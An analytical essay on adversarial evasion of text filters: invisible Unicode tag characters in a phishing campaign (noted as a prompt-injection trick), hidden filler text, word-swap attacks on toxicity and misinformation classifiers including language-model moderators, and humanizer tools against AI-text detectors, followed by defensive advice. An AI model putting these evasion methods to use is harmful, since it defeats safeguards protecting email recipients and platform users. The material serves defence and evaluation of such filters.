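Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) describes a phishing campaign that hid words from filters using a block of Unicode characters that most programs don't display. The characters were originally meant for tagging the language of a text, and security researchers know them mainly from prompt injection, where an attacker uses them to give a language model instructions that people can't see. In the phishing emails, which offered business loans, an invisible character split words such as "funding" in two. Recipients saw an ordinary word, but a filter looking for "funding" found no match, and a classifier might receive unfamiliar fragments.

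Microsoft found the campaign with a search designed to find hidden instructions. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day, fell almost to zero every weekend, and dropped sharply after 15 May. Nearly all the messages came from finance-themed sender domains, which numbered about 150 on the first day.

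In Microsoft's email product, over 99% of the messages set off checks that don't depend on detecting the invisible characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* concludes that the evasion failed, and the trick does seem to have achieved little against this product. But the 99% covers all the checks together, so it doesn't show whether the trick would have fooled a text classifier working alone, and it doesn't cover other companies' filters. Even 1% of 2.37 million is nearly 24,000 messages in a day. The senders kept using the characters for three months, and the wider campaign continued after they stopped.

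The characters also exposed the campaign, because ordinary email hardly ever contains them. The main exception is the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. Microsoft's first search kept matching legitimate messages with these flags, and a filter that blocked every match would have blocked those messages too. Other invisible characters appeared in phishing earlier, and Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) reported a steady rise in the use of two of them.

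### Hidden filler

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports over a million phishing emails since April that promised gift cards or expiring reward points. Formatting code in each email hid a block of harmless text from the recipient but not from software that reads the message's source. The hidden text was random stories, small talk or project notes, with words such as "puppy" and "training" to outweigh "rewards" and "expires".

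This is the good-word attack that Lowd and Meek described in 2005, with two improvements. The recipient never sees the good words, and a language model can write a different story for every message, so a filter can't recognise the filler from earlier emails.

Barracuda warns that filters built on language models are vulnerable because they often process an email's source without distinguishing visible text from hidden text. That is plausible, but the company sells email protection. Its million messages are the ones it detected, and it gives no figure for how many got past any filter. Hidden text can also be a warning sign, since *Too salty to handle* from Cisco Talos reports that it is far more common in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail.

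Invisible characters and hidden filler leave the visible message unchanged, so they satisfy any constraint that depends on readers. But the filler would break almost any limit on edits. Barracuda gives the example of 20 dangerous words inside a hidden story of 400 words, while many published attacks are allowed to change only 10% of the words.

A spammer's main difficulty is getting feedback, because a blocked message usually disappears. The senders of the loan emails used a legitimate marketing platform that tracks clicks, so they could have worked out roughly which versions were reaching people. Microsoft doesn't report that they did.

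### Abusive posts

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, adapted the usual word-level attack to abuse filters. Their attack, ToxicTrap, starts only from toxic texts that the classifier recognises, and it succeeds only if the classifier then calls the text benign. Some classifiers can give a text several labels at once, such as insult, threat and obscenity. Against these, the goal function requires

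$$F_{\text{benign}}(x_{adv})=1\quad\text{and}\quad F_t(x_{adv})=0\ \text{ for every toxic label } t.$$

If an attack removes the "threat" label from a post but leaves "insult", the platform could still block the post. The recommended version of ToxicTrap changes up to 10% of the words, using both misspellings and synonyms. Each replacement must keep the original word's part of speech, and the altered sentence must meet a minimum similarity to the original. ToxicTrap's success rates against multi-label classifiers exceeded 98%.

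In one example, "The village idiot" became "The village douche", and the predicted toxicity fell from 92.83% to 0.066%. The new text is at least as rude, so the classifier was plainly wrong. (One word in three is well over 10%, so the limit presumably rounds up to a whole word.)

Other examples are less convincing. In a tweet about a band, ToxicTrap changed a "shitty arena tour" to a "lousy" one. This keeps the meaning but removes the swear word, so a filter for offensive language should let it through. In another tweet, a homophobic slur became "wolf" when a masked language model supplied the replacements and "fatigue" when WordNet did, and neither is an insult. A synonym keeps the label only if it is as offensive as the original word, and the constraints don't ensure this. The 98% figure comes from attacks on a different classifier, but the constraints were similar, so it probably also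 includes texts that no longer needed blocking.

Yang and colleagues assume a more ordinary attacker, who has a normal user account and tries at most three versions of a message. Their attack places harmful words inside a harmless post and uses layout and emphasis to make them stand out. One test used a layout in which 92% of participants recognised the harmful message. Ten moderation systems flagged between 45% and 100% of the unaltered messages, depending on the system and the type of harm, but at most 16.7% of the altered ones, and often none. Across layouts, what people recognised and what the systems caught were "only weakly aligned".

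The participants knew the study was about harmful language, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling through comments. But in a control survey that contained only harmless posts, people reported harm in about 3% of cases.

The same study also tested three older attacks, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and a variant of TextFooler, on current moderation systems. Each system missed between 5.2% and 62.6% of the altered messages. These figures seem to include messages that the systems would have missed anyway, so the older attacks may have added very little. GPT-4o missed up to 11% of the unaltered messages, depending on the type of harm, and 7.6% to 10.0% of the altered ones. ShieldGemma 9B, an open moderation model, missed between 25% and 55% of the unaltered messages and about 38% of the altered ones.

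### False and manipulative content

In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, the BODEGA benchmark covers four tasks: recognising propaganda, checking claims against evidence, detecting rumours, and identifying articles from strongly partisan news sources. The attacker sees the classifier's scores, knows its general design, has its training data and can send any number of queries.

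*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, by Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, uses the same four tasks but allows only 50 queries per text. The researchers chose this limit because estimates of how many posts social media sites accept from one user range from 10 to 100 a day. In their attack, a language model rephrases the text one fragment at a time. The simple version submits these rephrasings as they are. The full version breaks them into small changes, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in", and uses beam search to combine the changes that help most.

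The table shows how often attacks changed a classifier's decision. The figures for attacks without a query limit are averages over four classifiers, and the others are for BERT alone, so the comparison is approximate.

| Task | Average length | BERT-Attack, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | Simple rephrasing, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 72% | 35% | 56% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 83% | 31% | 64% |
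| Rumours | 320 words | 62% | 5% | 17% |
| Partisan news | 709 words | 90% | 0% | 30% |

BERT-Attack fails completely on news articles because ranking the words uses up its queries before it changes any of them. Rephrasing makes larger changes per query. The full version of the rephrasing attack flips fewer decisions than the simple one (18.5% on news articles) but stays closer to the original text.

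Two linguists compared the full version's output with that of the strongest word-level attack for each task and classifier. When they had a preference, they judged that the language model's version kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They rated the two about equally natural for propaganda and rumours, but rated the word-level attacks more natural for claims with evidence. These judgements are relative, so they don't measure what share of either attack's output was valid.

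Some successful attacks in BODEGA would be useless to a real propagandist. One changes the year in a claim about a film from 1986 to 1987, while the evidence still gives 1986. The claim is now false, so the classifier is right to change its label. Another replaces a comma in the evidence with a question mark. Someone spreading a false claim can choose its wording but rarely controls the evidence that a fact-checker retrieves. The researchers argue that attackers can influence such material to some degree, since users write it. That is true of an open encyclopedia or a comment thread, but editing either one is much harder than rewording one's own post.

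Even with 50 queries, the language-model attack relies on the classifier's score, such as "27% credible". A real user would not have this score, because a platform would normally tell them only that it had rejected the post. The researchers kept the score deliberately, partly so that attackers could not use their method directly.

### Detecting machine-written text

Companies now sell consumers tools for evading detectors of machine-written text. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 tools that rewrite such text, most of them sold as "humanizers" that make it look human. Their makers market them mainly to students, and two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store were humanizers. The detector GPTZero caught 99.7% of machine-written academic texts before such tools rewrote them and about 60% afterward, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human writing.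 Masrour and colleagues work for a competing detector company, so that comparison calls for some caution.

Users of these tools evidently tolerate low-quality output. Some tools inserted invented citations or meaningless phrases. When GPT-4o was asked which version was more fluent, it picked the rewritten text over the original 26% of the time for the best group of tools and 3% for the worst.

Most studies of these detectors alter only machine-written text, because that is what a cheating student would do. But honest writers also submit text that software such as a grammar checker has changed. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, therefore altered both human-written and machine-written text and tested nine detectors, each set to flag 1% of unaltered human writing. The table shows some of their results. Binoculars is a detector that compares the predictions of two language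 models.

| Alteration | Machine text that Binoculars caught | Human text that Binoculars flagged | Human text that the worst detector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1% | 1% |
| Invisible characters | 80% | 62% | 98% |
| Look-alike letters | 16% | 0% | 71% |
| Machine paraphrase | 68% | 14% | 20% |
| Synonyms | 30% | 0% | 1% |
| Misspellings | 72% | 0% | 1% |

On a second collection of texts, two detectors flagged every human document that contained the invisible characters. A test that alters only the machine text cannot reveal this problem. A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. For a simple detector based on word probabilities, the AUROC was 0.752 without alterations. It rose to 0.996 when only the machine text contained invisible characters, but fell to 0.576, not much better than guessing,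 when both kinds of text did. Across 162 combinations of detector and alteration, 39 appeared to raise the AUROC when only the machine text was altered, but none produced a significant gain when the human text was altered in the same way.

The false-alarm rates near 100% are a worst case. The alteration inserted so many invisible characters that the new texts shared no three-character sequences with the originals, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Removing those characters brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1%. The paraphrase figures are more worrying for ordinary writers, since someone might use a program to polish an essay. On the second collection, one detector flagged 37% of human texts after a program translated them into another language and back. People could disagree about whether such a text still counts as human writing, but a student who wrote every idea in it would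 probably say it does.

Shortening a human-written text can be enough to make a detector falsely flag it as AI-generated. The detector RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, so an unaltered short exam answer could also lead to a false accusation.

### Do optimised word swaps model a real threat?

The observed email campaigns look quite different from the attacks in most research papers. They used invisible characters and hidden text instead of synonyms, and needed neither confidence scores nor a guided search. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' view that real attackers rarely need subtle changes.

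However, this evidence is biased towards crude tricks. Microsoft found its campaign by searching for unusual characters, and hidden text is visible in a message's source. A well-chosen synonym leaves no such trace, so the lack of reported synonym attacks is weak evidence that nobody uses them.

Word swaps matter for detectors of machine-written text. Masrour and colleagues found that some of the tools mainly replace words with synonyms. In Shill and Nandi's tests, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the share of machine-written texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%, without any search for the most effective swaps. The swaps were not optimised against a particular detector, since all nine were given the same altered texts. Synonyms also can't be cleaned out of a text the way invisible characters can.

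An optimised search needs a target that returns scores and accepts hundreds of queries. A publicly available classifier fits this better than a closed service does, because an attacker can download it and query it privately. The published attacks are therefore a realistic threat to a platform that runs an open model unchanged. They are better seen as a stress test for a closed service, where rewriting with a language model is a more likely danger because it works with far fewer attempts. Przybyła and colleagues point out that researchers have no good alternative to simulation, because attacking live platforms would usually be illegal and could spread the content that the filters are meant to stop.

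### Running a classifier that people want to fool

Limiting queries helps but is not enough. In the 50-query test, a version of BERT-Attack that tried words in random order still flipped 11% of decisions on partisan news, while the original flipped none. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts, just as the phishing campaign spread its mail over many domains. Przybyła and colleagues describe XARELLO, an attack that is trained on many texts against the same classifier and then needs far fewer queries for each new one. Updating the classifier often may remove this advantage. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) argues that rate limits and charges per query make it impractical to train an attack by reinforcement learning against a commercial misinformation detector.

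A service can hide its confidence scores from users and tell them only whether it has accepted a text. Label-only attacks still work, but they usually need more queries, so hiding scores and limiting queries work better together.

For email, the most useful step is to classify what the recipient sees. Microsoft's filter can take a picture of a message and read the text from it, which removes both invisible characters and hidden filler. This might not stop the layouts Yang and colleagues tested, because extracting the text discards the emphasis that makes the harmful words stand out. Email filters can also use evidence besides the text, such as the sender's history and the destination of links. A detector of machine-written essays has only the text, so the classifier's mistakes are more likely to become mistakes by the whole system.

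Monitoring should cover patterns across messages as well as within them. The loan campaign stood out because a rare kind of character suddenly appeared in over a million emails a day. Most of the searches in research papers would also be easy to spot on a real platform, since they submit dozens or hundreds of nearly identical texts in a row.

If human reviewers see only the texts that the classifier is unsure about, they will never see the altered "village idiot", because its predicted toxicity is only 0.066%. They therefore also need to see a random sample of the texts the classifier accepted and anything users report. Where a flag can lead to punishment, as with student essays, the reviewer needs evidence other than the score, such as earlier drafts.

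A detector's accuracy on unaltered text is a poor guide to how well it withstands attacks. When Shill and Nandi gave the detector Fast-DetectGPT a stronger pair of language models, its AUROC on unaltered text rose from 0.828 to 0.854, but the share of human documents it flagged after invisible characters were inserted rose from 2% to nearly 100%. They recommend testing detectors on both altered human text and altered machine text at a fixed false-alarm rate, and reporting results separately by text length and by the model that wrote the machine text. Even without an attack, a detector's performance can depend heavily on which model wrote the text. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored only 0.430, worse than guessing, on text from the older model MPT.
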